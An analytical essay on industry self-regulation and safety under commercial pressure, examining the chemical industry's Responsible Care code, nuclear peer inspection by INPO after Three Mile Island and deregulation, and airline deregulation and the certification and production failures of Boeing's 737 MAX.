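An industry code protects a shared reputation, so firms can free ride on it. King and Lenox distinguish two forms of free riding. In the first, a firm joins, files its reports and quietly does less than it promised. In the second, which economists call adverse selection, the worst firms are the most eager to join because they have the most to hide. If outsiders can't tell good members from bad ones, they learn little from a firm's membership, and careful firms gain little by being careful.

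The membership figures fit adverse selection only loosely. Most of the original members already belonged to the association when it adopted the code, so they had not joined to hide poor performance behind it. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 were dirtier than their peers, but so were firms that left, and King and Lenox did not find that dirty firms rushed to join the programme. Dirtier firms may also have joined because they had the most to learn.

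Gunningham also identifies a conflict within the industry. Large multinationals have famous names to protect and expect to be in business for decades, so they have reason to pay to protect the industry's reputation. Small firms have less to lose from public distrust, and investors push companies of every size for short-term profits. He concludes that the code needed the support of government regulation and outside oversight.

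Barnett and King's evidence suggests that the code did protect the industry's reputation. They measured how much the shares of other chemical firms fell after an accident at one of them. These losses increased after Bhopal and decreased after the industry adopted Responsible Care. Fading memories of Bhopal could explain part of the decrease. But the code began with community outreach, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising, so the industry could well have improved its image without making its plants cleaner. The better image may even have weakened the code, because firms that suffer less from a rival's accident have less reason to press that rival to improve.

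Defenders of self-regulation reply that firms will keep their promises if the alternative is sufficiently strict regulation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a theoretical model by Dawson and Segerson in which the government will impose stricter rules if a voluntary programme fails. Some firms then comply even though others free ride, because the new rules would cost them more than compliance does. This works only if the threat is credible and enough firms believe that their own effort could determine whether the programme succeeds.

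King and Lenox draw a similar lesson from the nuclear industry, where a federal regulator backed a stronger system of peer inspection. They propose that a code needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the industry and know enough to judge its performance. Responsible Care isn't a full test of this idea, because even after 2005 it added outside checks without clearly adding penalties.

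In the 2014 draft by Li and colleagues, facilities had fewer accidents after federal safety inspections and fines. This does not establish that government enforcement works better, because accidents themselves trigger inspections. A facility that has a rare accident will usually have none in the next few years, so the years after an inspection look safe by comparison even if the inspector changed nothing. The estimates also imply that a single extra inspection removes about 90% of an average facility's accident risk, which is too large to take at face value.

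## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and after deregulation

American nuclear operators built a stronger system of self-regulation than the chemical industry did. On March 28, 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to strict government rules. That December, the utilities that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades every commercial nuclear plant in the country.

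INPO works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down, so INPO's history shows how well self-regulation can work with a strong regulator behind it. From the late 1990s, this system also had to cope with a sudden rise in output, as utilities sold about half of the country's reactors into competitive markets and the new owners generated much more electricity from them.

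### Why utilities policed one another

Joseph Rees studied INPO's early years in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title echoes Detroit Edison's head, Walter McCarthy, who told other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Taylor and Wolak (2012) explain in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk in the Financial Services* that a country can close all its reactors after a bad accident, including those of the most careful company, because electricity has other sources. Several European countries decided to abandon nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan.

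A shared reputation isn't always enough, though. It didn't stop free riding under Responsible Care, and officials told Rees that each nuclear utility behaved like an "island unto itself" before Three Mile Island.

Cooperation was probably easier for nuclear utilities than for chemical firms. Only a few dozen utilities operated reactors, and most didn't compete with one another because each sold electricity in its own territory. State regulators also set prices to cover a utility's costs, so customers paid for most of the safety work.

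### How INPO inspects and grades a plant

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described how it worked around 2010. INPO fully inspected each of the 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities for that inspection only. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

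The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two reviewing its findings and discussing them with INPO's president. On site, it watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, engineering, training and how the plant corrected its own faults. INPO avoided checklists because they encourage managers to tick boxes. After the review, the plant had to list what it would do about each problem, and INPO followed up most closely at weak plants.

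Only the utility's chief executive and the site's managers see the results of inspections by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO originally sent its reports to the whole industry to shame poor performers. Rees read dozens of them and found from their tactful wording that the inspectors were clearly holding back, because chief executives were nervous about the possible consequences of candid reports. According to INPO's chief executive at the time Taylor and Wolak wrote, confidentiality made discussions more open.

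Once a year, INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a private room and shows them the grade of every plant, from 1 (best) to 5. Around 2010, about 40% of plants had a 1, 40% to 50% had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain the grade at the meeting. One chief executive told Rees that this practice was "management by embarrassment". A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

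The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. A mutual company owned by the utilities insures nuclear plants against damage and lost production. It reviews INPO's assessments and charges less for plants with good grades. A utility that left INPO would probably lose its cover, so membership is formally voluntary but required in practice. But federal law limits what an operator owes the public after an accident, so even an accurately priced premium doesn't reflect the full cost of a disaster.

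### The regulator behind INPO

INPO has no legal power to close a plant. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, some members challenged it during its first five years. Its authority became clear at Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric plant where INPO inspectors began reporting serious problems in December 1984. Some employees were asleep on duty. INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters, and its president met the company's chief executive, but inspectors still found many problems on later visits.

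INPO's concerns then prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. The new managers made the changes INPO wanted. Peer pressure succeeded, but it took more than three years and a federal shutdown order.

The National Commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government regulation but cannot replace it. It cited a voluntary 2004 programme in which the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks. During the housing boom, banks such as Bear Stearns failed to allow for a sharp fall in house prices, and the agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Taylor and Wolak add that banks have less reason than nuclear utilities to police one another, because governments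 regard banking as essential and won't close all the banks when one fails. They suggest studying whether finance could have a body like INPO, and others have proposed one for AI developers.

### Has INPO made plants safer?

American reactors became much more reliable after Three Mile Island. Taylor and Wolak cite a 1996 study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, which found that the risk of an unplanned shutdown had been falling as plants gained experience and fell faster after the accident. The plants with the highest risk improved most. Pressure from chief executives on the worst performers could explain this, although very bad records also tend to improve by chance.

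No one can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC changed its own oversight at the same time. INPO's index of plant performance almost doubled between 1995 and 2004, but the index includes electricity output as well as safety. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has criticised INPO for inspecting some plants too leniently and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

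INPO probably helped, given Peach Bottom and the pattern of improvement. But the industry's prices covered its costs at the time, so a utility gained little by skimping on safety.

### More electricity from the same reactors

That changed when states opened their electricity markets to competition. A regulated utility could charge customers for its approved costs, but the new owners earned only what the market paid for their electricity, so they lost income when a reactor stopped.

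Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram measured the effect on output using 40 years of records from individual reactors. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, Picker's summary of their study, reports that operating efficiency rose by 10 percentage points with deregulation and the merging of ownership. This is more than a 10% rise in output, since a reactor that goes from 80% to 90% of its maximum output produces 12.5% more electricity. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019), a replication with more years of data, also found that output rose after the sales.

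Ten percentage points equal about 36 extra days at full power each year. Most of the gain came from fewer days out of service. Better maintenance may have prevented breakdowns, or owners may have rushed the planned shutdowns in which much inspection and repair takes place. Output figures can't distinguish between the two.

Picker puts the profit from an extra hour of operation at about $120,000 for a typical plant. Taylor and Wolak's prices and costs imply only about $40,000 for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, though Picker's figure may cover several reactors at one site or assume a higher price. At these rates, a day out of service cost owners about $1 million to $3 million, which gave them a strong reason to keep their reactors running. By comparison, INPO's entire 2010 budget was about $950,000 per reactor.

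### Safety after the sales

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tested whether producing this extra output made reactors less safe. It used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at reactors that utilities sold with the change at those they kept. Suppose sold reactors went from 1.0 emergency shutdowns a year to 0.6, while the others went from 1.0 to 0.7. The second group suggests that sold reactors would have improved by 0.3 anyway, so the estimated effect of the sale is a reduction of 0.1 shutdowns a year.

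She looked at "initiating events" (unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction), fires, serious enforcement actions by the NRC, and workers' exposure to radiation. All of them fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, after she adjusted for differences in technology and size. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. But the sold reactors ran for more hours, so even an unchanged number of events would have meant a lower rate per hour of operation.

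Five years later, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) challenged the result for initiating events. After correcting what they considered errors in data and method, Lei and Tsai found much smaller and less significant effects. When they used only data from before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019), in the same volume of the journal.

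The dependence on 2008 and 2009 seriously weakens the claim that the sales made reactors safer. Half of the sales had taken place by 2001, so an effect of new ownership should have been visible well before 2008. Some plants may also have been sold after an unusually bad period. Millstone in Connecticut, for example, had a very poor safety record in the mid-1990s and was sold in 2001. Including the bad years in a comparison could make a recovery that began before the sale look like an effect of new ownership.

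The finding that output increased still stands, and there is no sign that safety got worse. Neither Hausman nor her critics found that competition increased emergency shutdowns. Lei and Tsai's criticism doesn't concern fires, enforcement actions or radiation exposure, where Hausman's results also point towards improvement. However, as Hausman notes, all these measures are only indirect evidence about the risk of a meltdown.

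### When lost sales encourage safety

The metal mines became more dangerous when their output became more valuable, but the reactors didn't. Hausman suggests that the new owners improved management and maintenance because safety problems can lead to long shutdowns and lost sales.

Suppose a repair would keep a reactor shut for one more day, losing $1 million in profit, but would reduce the chance of a later six-month shutdown by one percentage point. That shutdown would lose about $180 million in profit, so the repair saves $1.8 million on average and is worth doing. If the profit on each hour doubles permanently, both the cost and the saving double, and the repair is still worth doing. New parts and extra staff become a better investment, because their cost doesn't rise with the price of electricity. Most injuries in a mine don't stop production for months, so a higher price for what the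 mine produces gives its owner less reason to prevent them.

The calculation changes if the high price is temporary. Taylor and Wolak warn that price spikes could tempt an owner to keep running a reactor it would otherwise shut down for safety reasons. Wholesale electricity usually cost $50 to $60 per megawatt-hour when they wrote, but the price in Texas reached $3,000 in the summer of 2011. A reactor costs about $15 per megawatt-hour to run, so at that price its owner earned roughly 75 times the usual hourly profit. The owner would do better to delay a one-day repair during such a spike, because the repair would cost $75 million in lost profit instead of $1 million, while the later shutdown it might prevent would still cost only $180 million.

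Hausman's explanation also relies on a regulator that can close unsafe plants. Without one, an owner would lose no sales by running a plant with a worn part that hadn't yet failed. She thinks strict regulation is always necessary because the law limits an owner's liability. She adds that her results may not apply to a plant that is about to close for good, because its owner has few future sales to protect.

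### The speed of change

While the sales were under way, the NRC commissioned a study of how deregulation had affected safety elsewhere. In *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* (2001), the engineer Vicki Bier and colleagues examined American airlines, American railroads and British nuclear power. In each case the government freed prices or sold companies but kept its safety rules, so these are also cases of commercial pressure under outside regulation. The team relied on interviews and published research, and did no statistical analysis of its own.

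Railroads, like airlines, generally had better safety records after deregulation than before. Annual investment in track maintenance rose fivefold even as employment halved, and track-related safety problems declined. But railroads could also close unprofitable lines, which improved their finances, and the federal rail safety agency was becoming more active. The team also heard concerns that railroads were under-reporting safety problems.

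British nuclear managers paid closer attention to safety rules and equipment reliability once they had to compete. They also cut many jobs and relied more on contractors, and inspectors worried that the plants were losing staff who understood them. The regulator responded with a new licence condition that required companies to show how they would maintain safety before they made major changes to their organisation. The job cuts might have gone further if large subsidies had not protected the industry's finances in the first years after privatization.

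Bier's team concluded that competition was compatible with a reasonable safety record, especially where safety also helps production. They warned mainly about the size and speed of the changes. In Meiller (2001), *Prof studies nuclear safety in deregulated landscape*, Bier says that rapid job cuts and mergers can cause safety problems during the transition because they change who is responsible for what. This danger differs from the opportunity cost of safety, since a reorganisation can cause confusion even if output stays the same. Hausman's study averages over many years after a sale, which could easily obscure a dangerous first year.

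According to Meiller, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had lost about 20% of its staff and budget in seven years, just as mergers and sales were giving it more to check.

### Millstone and Davis-Besse

INPO and the NRC were both inspecting plants regularly when serious failures occurred at Millstone and Davis-Besse. Northeast Utilities ran three reactors at Millstone, and in the years before the Connecticut market opened, it cut costs to prepare for competition. In *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety*, the economists Paul MacAvoy and Jean Rosenthal argue that this strategy compromised maintenance and safety.

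George Galatis, an engineer at the company, found that it was moving hot fuel from Millstone's oldest reactor into the storage pool sooner than the reactor's licence allowed, which shortened refuelling. He complained to his managers and then to the NRC, and in March 1996 *Time* magazine put his story on its cover. By the end of that month all three reactors were out of service. Two stayed shut for more than two years, and the oldest never reopened. In 1999 the company pleaded guilty to federal crimes that included making false statements to the NRC.

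The long shutdown cost Northeast Utilities far more than faster refuelling could have saved. A company can therefore neglect safety even when neglect is likely to be very expensive. The threat of lost sales deters neglect only if managers expect to be caught or expect something to break.

At Davis-Besse in Ohio, cooling water containing boric acid leaked through a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel. Over several years, the acid ate a hole about the size of a football through more than six inches of steel. When workers discovered it in March 2002, only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the high-pressure water inside. Warning signs had included rust that kept clogging air filters, and the plant had repeatedly postponed a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect and clean. In its own investigation, the company blamed a focus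 on production, combined with doing the minimum that regulations required.

The NRC could have found the hole sooner. In 2001 it asked plants at high risk of cracked nozzles to inspect them by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until its next refuelling shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that it did so largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. Hausman thinks the prospect of lost sales made other plants safer, but at Davis-Besse it helped keep a dangerous reactor running.

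Neither plant had been sold when its problems developed, so these cases provide little evidence about how the buyers of other reactors behaved. They do show that a plant could deteriorate for years under two sets of inspectors. Davis-Besse also shows the limits of the available measures of safety, because the corrosion caused no emergency shutdown and so would not have appeared in counts of initiating events.

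The hole formed slowly enough that INPO inspectors almost certainly visited while it was growing. INPO's reports are confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the inspectors missed the signs or reported them to managers who did too little. In the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026, INPO says it began a new programme of inspection visits in 2003 after several leaks corroded reactor components. It published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* in 2004.

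The NRC had considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it had inspected Davis-Besse less than it might have. The NRC and INPO both still concentrate on plants with known problems. For 2025, the NRC put five of the country's 95 operating reactors in the second of its five performance categories, which brings extra inspections (Davies, 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*). Since 2021, INPO has alternated full peer reviews with smaller visits by a basic team of only four people. Weaker plants get larger teams and closer monitoring. This is a sensible use of limited staff if the ratings are accurate, but it makes hidden problems at highly rated plants less likely to be found.

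## Airlines after deregulation and Boeing's 737 MAX

American airlines faced open competition two decades before the nuclear plants did. Until 1978 a federal agency controlled airlines' routes and fares. Congress then ended those controls but left safety regulation in place, as the trade body Airlines for America notes in *Safety Record of U.S. Air Carriers*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to write the safety rules and inspect the airlines, so their record is evidence of how safety holds up when an industry grows under outside regulation.

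Boeing builds many of the airlines' aircraft, and the FAA delegated much of its checking to Boeing's own employees. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under this arrangement while it was losing orders to its European rival Airbus. Two crashes within two years of the aircraft's entry into service killed 346 people.

### Traffic and accidents after 1978

Passenger-miles on the largest American airlines doubled between 1975 and 1985, growing by 7.5% a year. Rose (1991) reports in *Fear of Flying?* that accidents per flight were 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before.

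Accident rates had been falling for decades before deregulation, so a further fall doesn't prove that deregulation was harmless. Rose therefore fitted a trend to the rates from 1955 to 1977 and extended it. Rates after 1978 stayed close to that trend. They were slightly above it from 1987 to 1990, but she warned that four years were too few to tell bad luck from a real rise in risk.

Later figures are mostly reassuring. The rates below are based on the yearly counts in *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* and exclude the four hijackings of September 11, 2001.

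| | Aircraft-miles a year | Fatal accidents per billion miles | All accidents per billion miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1970 and 1975 | 2.6 billion | 2.1 | 18 |
| 1980 and 1985 | 3.3 billion | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| 1990–1995 | 5.2 billion | 0.7 | 4.8 |
| 1996–2000 | 6.8 billion | 0.4 | 7.2 |
| 2001–2005 | 7.6 billion | 0.2 | 5.4 |

The rise in the last column in the late 1990s is at least partly an artefact. In 1997 the FAA moved many small commuter airlines into the same category as the large ones, which added their accidents to that category.

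Departures are a better measure of exposure than miles, because most accidents happen near takeoff or landing. The rate of all accidents per departure has hardly changed since the early 1980s. It was 3.4 per million departures at large airlines in 1981–86, 2.7 in 2004 according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2006), and 3.1 in 2014. But these figures include accidents in which, for example, someone broke an ankle in turbulence. Fatal accidents fell from 0.22 per million departures at the established jet airlines in 1979–85 to an average of about 0.13 at all scheduled airlines in 2000–2004. From February 2009 to January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one passenger.

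Rose reports a study by Oster and Zorn which found that, at the established airlines, accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71% between 1970–78 and 1979–85, more than accidents as a whole. If competition had led airlines to neglect maintenance, these accidents would probably have risen. In another study Rose reviews, Kennet followed the histories of 42 jet engines. Airlines waited longer between workshop visits after deregulation, but the engines were no more likely to shut down, so some of the earlier maintenance had apparently added very little safety.

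### New and fast-growing airlines

Deregulation also let in new airlines, whose safety record is harder to interpret. Barnett and Higgins, whom Rose cites, estimated a passenger's risk of death in 1979–86 at 1 in 11.8 million flights on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new ones. But the estimate for new airlines rests on only three fatal accidents, each at a different airline. Most economists who counted all accidents, which are more numerous, found new airlines no worse than old ones.

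ValuJet is the clearest case of a single airline that grew too fast. It began flying in October 1993 with two aircraft and had about fifty by May 1996, when one of them caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had packed used oxygen generators as cargo without making them safe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal accident investigator, blamed the contractor, ValuJet's poor supervision of it, and the FAA, which had not required smoke detectors in that type of cargo hold. The FAA, an outside regulator, had noticed the problem but was too slow to act. Three months before the crash, its staff had suggested in an internal memo that the agency reconsider ValuJet's licence to fly.

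Regulation probably did more to improve safety at the small commuter airlines that took over many routes to small towns. In 1978 the FAA tightened its rules on these airlines' pilot qualifications, training, maintenance and equipment. Their passenger death rate fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85, mostly because equipment failure, pilot error and weather, all of which the new rules addressed, caused fewer accidents.

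### Profits and accidents

Competition can also affect safety by making airlines poorer. To test this, Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, used records of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She assumed that each airline's expected number of accidents in a year was

departures × exp(βX)

where X stands for the airline's characteristics, such as its average flight length, its experience and its operating margin in the previous year. The operating margin is profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. She used the previous year's margin because an accident can itself reduce profits in the year it happens.

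Rose's main estimate of β for the margin was −0.969. A margin 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher was therefore associated with about 7.4% fewer accidents (0.969 × 0.076). For a typical airline of the 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. The explanation therefore can't simply be that good managers run airlines that are both safe and profitable.

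The effect was strongest at the smaller airlines, where the same rise in margin went with about 15% to 21% fewer accidents. At the largest airlines Rose found no clear effect. The differences between size groups were statistically significant for incidents, the less serious hazards that airlines reported to the FAA, but not for accidents. To explain the differences, she suggests that large airlines can borrow more easily, or that the FAA watches them more closely and leaves them less room to economise.

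Rose's estimates, like the comparisons between coal mines, show the benefit of financial slack, not the effect of an industry-wide boom. They also suggest that lost profits had little influence on the overall safety record. By her main estimate, margins would have to fall by about 80 percentage points to cancel the 54% improvement, a drop no airline could survive.

### Independent investigators and confidential reports

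Airlines also learn from accidents and near misses in ways that don't depend on an employer's goodwill. Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975. The board can't fine anyone or write rules, but it publishes its findings even when they embarrass an airline, a manufacturer or the FAA.

Confidential reporting began after a TWA flight approaching Washington in December 1974 descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn TWA's.

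In 1975 the FAA invited pilots to report mistakes, but many didn't trust the agency because it could suspend their licences. Since 1976 they have sent their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names and shares the lessons. The FAA waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. A pilot whose airline is pressing pilots to fly on time can therefore report a hazard without telling a manager.

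These arrangements covered every airline at once, so nobody can say how many accidents they prevented. But they existed throughout the period of growth and worked the same way whether business was good or bad.

### The A320neo and the decision to modify the 737

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its most popular aircraft with new engines that Airbus promised would use about 15% less fuel. Boeing was considering a new aircraft to replace the 737, which had first flown in 1967. Then in July 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, agreed to order 260 Airbus aircraft. The following month Boeing's board approved a 737 with new engines instead, because a new design would have taken years longer.

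Airlines also wanted to avoid retraining their pilots. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots who already flew the 737 needed simulator training for the MAX. Engineers therefore had a commercial reason to make the MAX feel like the older 737 and to avoid features that might lead regulators to require more training.

In March 2017 the FAA approved the MAX through an amended certificate, which treated it as a new version of an existing aircraft. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020).

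### How the flight-control software gained authority

The larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wing, which could push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Boeing then found a similar handling problem at low speed during flight tests, and in 2016 it extended MCAS to deal with it.

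| | Original design | Design after March 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where it operated | High-speed manoeuvres | High and low speeds |
| What triggered it | Steep nose angle and strong g-force | Steep nose angle alone |
| Sensors needed to agree | Two different kinds | One sensor |
| Largest movement at one activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

The new version of MCAS could move the stabilizer four times as far, based on a single sensor's reading. It could also activate again each time the pilot corrected it. A small aid for rare manoeuvres had become powerful enough to crash the aircraft, but Boeing did not redo the safety analysis as if MCAS were a new system.

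Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds. On that assumption, an MCAS failure was not severe enough to require a second sensor. But in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to unwanted movements of the stabilizer without the several other alarms a faulty sensor would set off at the same time.

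On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than twenty times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta before the aircraft hit the sea. All 189 people on board died. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, Boeing's assumption about pilots and the absence of MCAS from the flight manual. They also found that a repair shop in Florida had set the sensor wrongly, that Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after trouble on its previous flight, and that the crew had communicated poorly.

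An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. The Ethiopian investigators blamed repeated nose-down commands from MCAS. The NTSB agreed about MCAS but objected that the Ethiopian report included too little about the crew, who had left the engines at takeoff power. A system that pushes an airliner toward the ground because of one bad sensor is an unsafe design, although Boeing's defenders are right that better maintenance or flying might have saved either aircraft. Boeing has since changed MCAS to compare two sensors and activate only once.

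### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

To certify a new aircraft model, Boeing proposes how it will show that each part of the design meets the FAA's safety standards, and the FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to delegate. For delegated findings, Boeing's engineers submit evidence to a separate unit of Boeing employees, who decide whether it is good enough. These employees legally represent the FAA, but Boeing pays them. Such representatives reported directly to the FAA until 2009, but when the MAX was certified they reported to Boeing managers, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 of them.

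The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff, is the fullest account, and it found that this arrangement had failed. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), it blamed production pressure, bad design assumptions, concealment and the conflict of interest of the representatives at Boeing, among other things. Several of these representatives knew of the ten-second simulator test, and none told the FAA. In a 2016 survey inside Boeing, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

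Boeing employees other than the representatives concealed information from the FAA. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the flight manual, and FAA officials who knew only about the weaker version agreed. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. The chief technical pilot was later acquitted of fraud.

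The FAA also made a serious mistake. After the Lion Air crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came about three months after that analysis.

### The case for delegation

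Boeing and the FAA said the MAX had complied with the certification rules. The committee largely accepted this but thought the compliance made matters worse, because a system that could approve such an aircraft was defective.

The practical defence of delegation is that the manufacturer has the experts. According to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, the FAA has about 400 certification engineers and Boeing has more than 40,000 engineers. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that taking all certification work in-house would require roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in 2020 that delegation was effective and should continue. The committee also doubted that certifying the MAX as an entirely new model would have made it safer.

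American regulators have delegated certification work in some form since before the jet age, and airlines' accident rates fell as they flew aircraft certified that way. But an international panel that reviewed the MAX for the FAA in 2019 found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did certification work for the agency, and that nobody had given the FAA a complete picture of MCAS. Delegation works well when the manufacturer tells the regulator about design changes that matter and the regulator has enough staff to understand them.

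Reputation is a weaker safeguard for a manufacturer than one might expect. McDonnell Douglas lost about 10% of its market value in the days after one of its DC-10s crashed in 1979, and about 10% more when the FAA grounded the model. Rose reports that after a 1989 DC-10 crash that led to no grounding, the company's shares followed the market. The MAX cost Boeing more than $20 billion mainly because regulators grounded it for twenty months.

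The two arrangements therefore differed in who controlled the reporting of safety problems. An airline under pressure to cut costs still faced federal inspectors, and its pilots could report hazards to NASA. At Boeing, the information that MCAS had become stronger and that a pilot had failed to control it could reach the FAA only through employees of the company that wanted the aircraft finished. Congress responded in December 2020 by giving the FAA power to approve Boeing's choice of representatives and making it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

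The two cases also differed in how early problems could show up. Airlines make millions of flights a year and get early warning from small failures. A new aircraft design has no such history when it enters service, and the first clear sign of a flaw may be a crash. A regulator that did all the work itself could also have accepted the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds, which was in line with the FAA's own guidance.

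### The door plug

Certifying a design is separate from checking that the factory builds it correctly. Boeing raised 737 output from about 31 a month in 2010 to 52 in mid-2018. That summer Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, urged his superiors to stop the line because tired staff were working out of sequence and making mistakes, but Boeing did not stop it. No accident investigation has established that factory defects caused either MAX crash.

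On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX at about 16,000 feet, six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's Renton factory had removed the plug's four bolts during a repair and never put them back. Any one of the bolts could have prevented the accident, according to Michigan Public (2025), and investigators still don't know who closed the plug.

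The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* explains how the mistake got past Boeing's checks. Only certain technicians were supposed to open or close a door plug, and none of them was working when somebody closed this one. Nobody inspected the work because quality inspectors check recorded jobs, and this one wasn't recorded.

The NTSB named Boeing's failure to train, guide and supervise its workers as the probable cause of the accident. It also blamed the FAA for ineffective inspections and audits (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks in an FAA audit of 737 production after the accident.

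Boeing was increasing output again when it built this aircraft in 2023, so the case fits the idea that production pressure weakens safety. But the probable cause concerns training and supervision, which can fail whether or not output is rising.

The Alaska accident is also weak evidence against delegating airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each new aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA had taken back the power to issue these certificates for the MAX in November 2019, so a government inspector had signed off the Alaska aircraft. By then the cabin wall covered the place where the bolts were missing, and a final inspection can't make up for missing factory records, whoever does it.

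### The production cap and the certificates in late 2026

After the door plug accident, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 a month. Safety regulators rarely limit a company's growth directly. The cap meant Boeing couldn't increase output by rushing and had to satisfy the FAA about quality before it could grow.

The FAA allowed Boeing to raise 737 MAX production to 42 a month in October 2025, and in May 2026 Boeing passed another FAA review to raise it to 47. News reports differ on whether a cap still exists. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* (2026) states that the FAA lifted it in 2025, while The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* describes output in May 2026 as capped at 42. Either way, Boeing has gone through an FAA review before each increase.

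By late October 2026, production problems rather than the regulator's permission were holding Boeing back. The company had hoped to build 47 MAX aircraft a month over the summer but couldn't make wings fast enough, according to Khaleej Times' *Boeing jetliner production challenges weigh on third-quarter results* (2026). Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, expected stabilising production at 47 to take into early 2027, AviationPros' *Boeing Won't Increase MAX Production Rate Again This Year, Ortberg Says* (2026) reported. Boeing delivered 363 MAX aircraft from January to September, about 40 a month and a record for those months.

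Boeing has also regained the power to issue airworthiness certificates. The FAA had first planned to return it in 2023, before the door plug accident. The Transportation Department's inspector general later criticised that plan because it had no objective criteria and because problems found in 737 inspections were increasing at the time.

The FAA was more careful the second time it let Boeing issue certificates. From September 29, 2025, FAA inspectors and Boeing's representatives issued them in alternate weeks for some MAX and 787 aircraft. After eight months, the two groups had reported "comparable production quality findings", according to FAA (2026). On July 20, 2026, Boeing resumed issuing certificates for all new aircraft of both models. The FAA still inspects and audits the factories.

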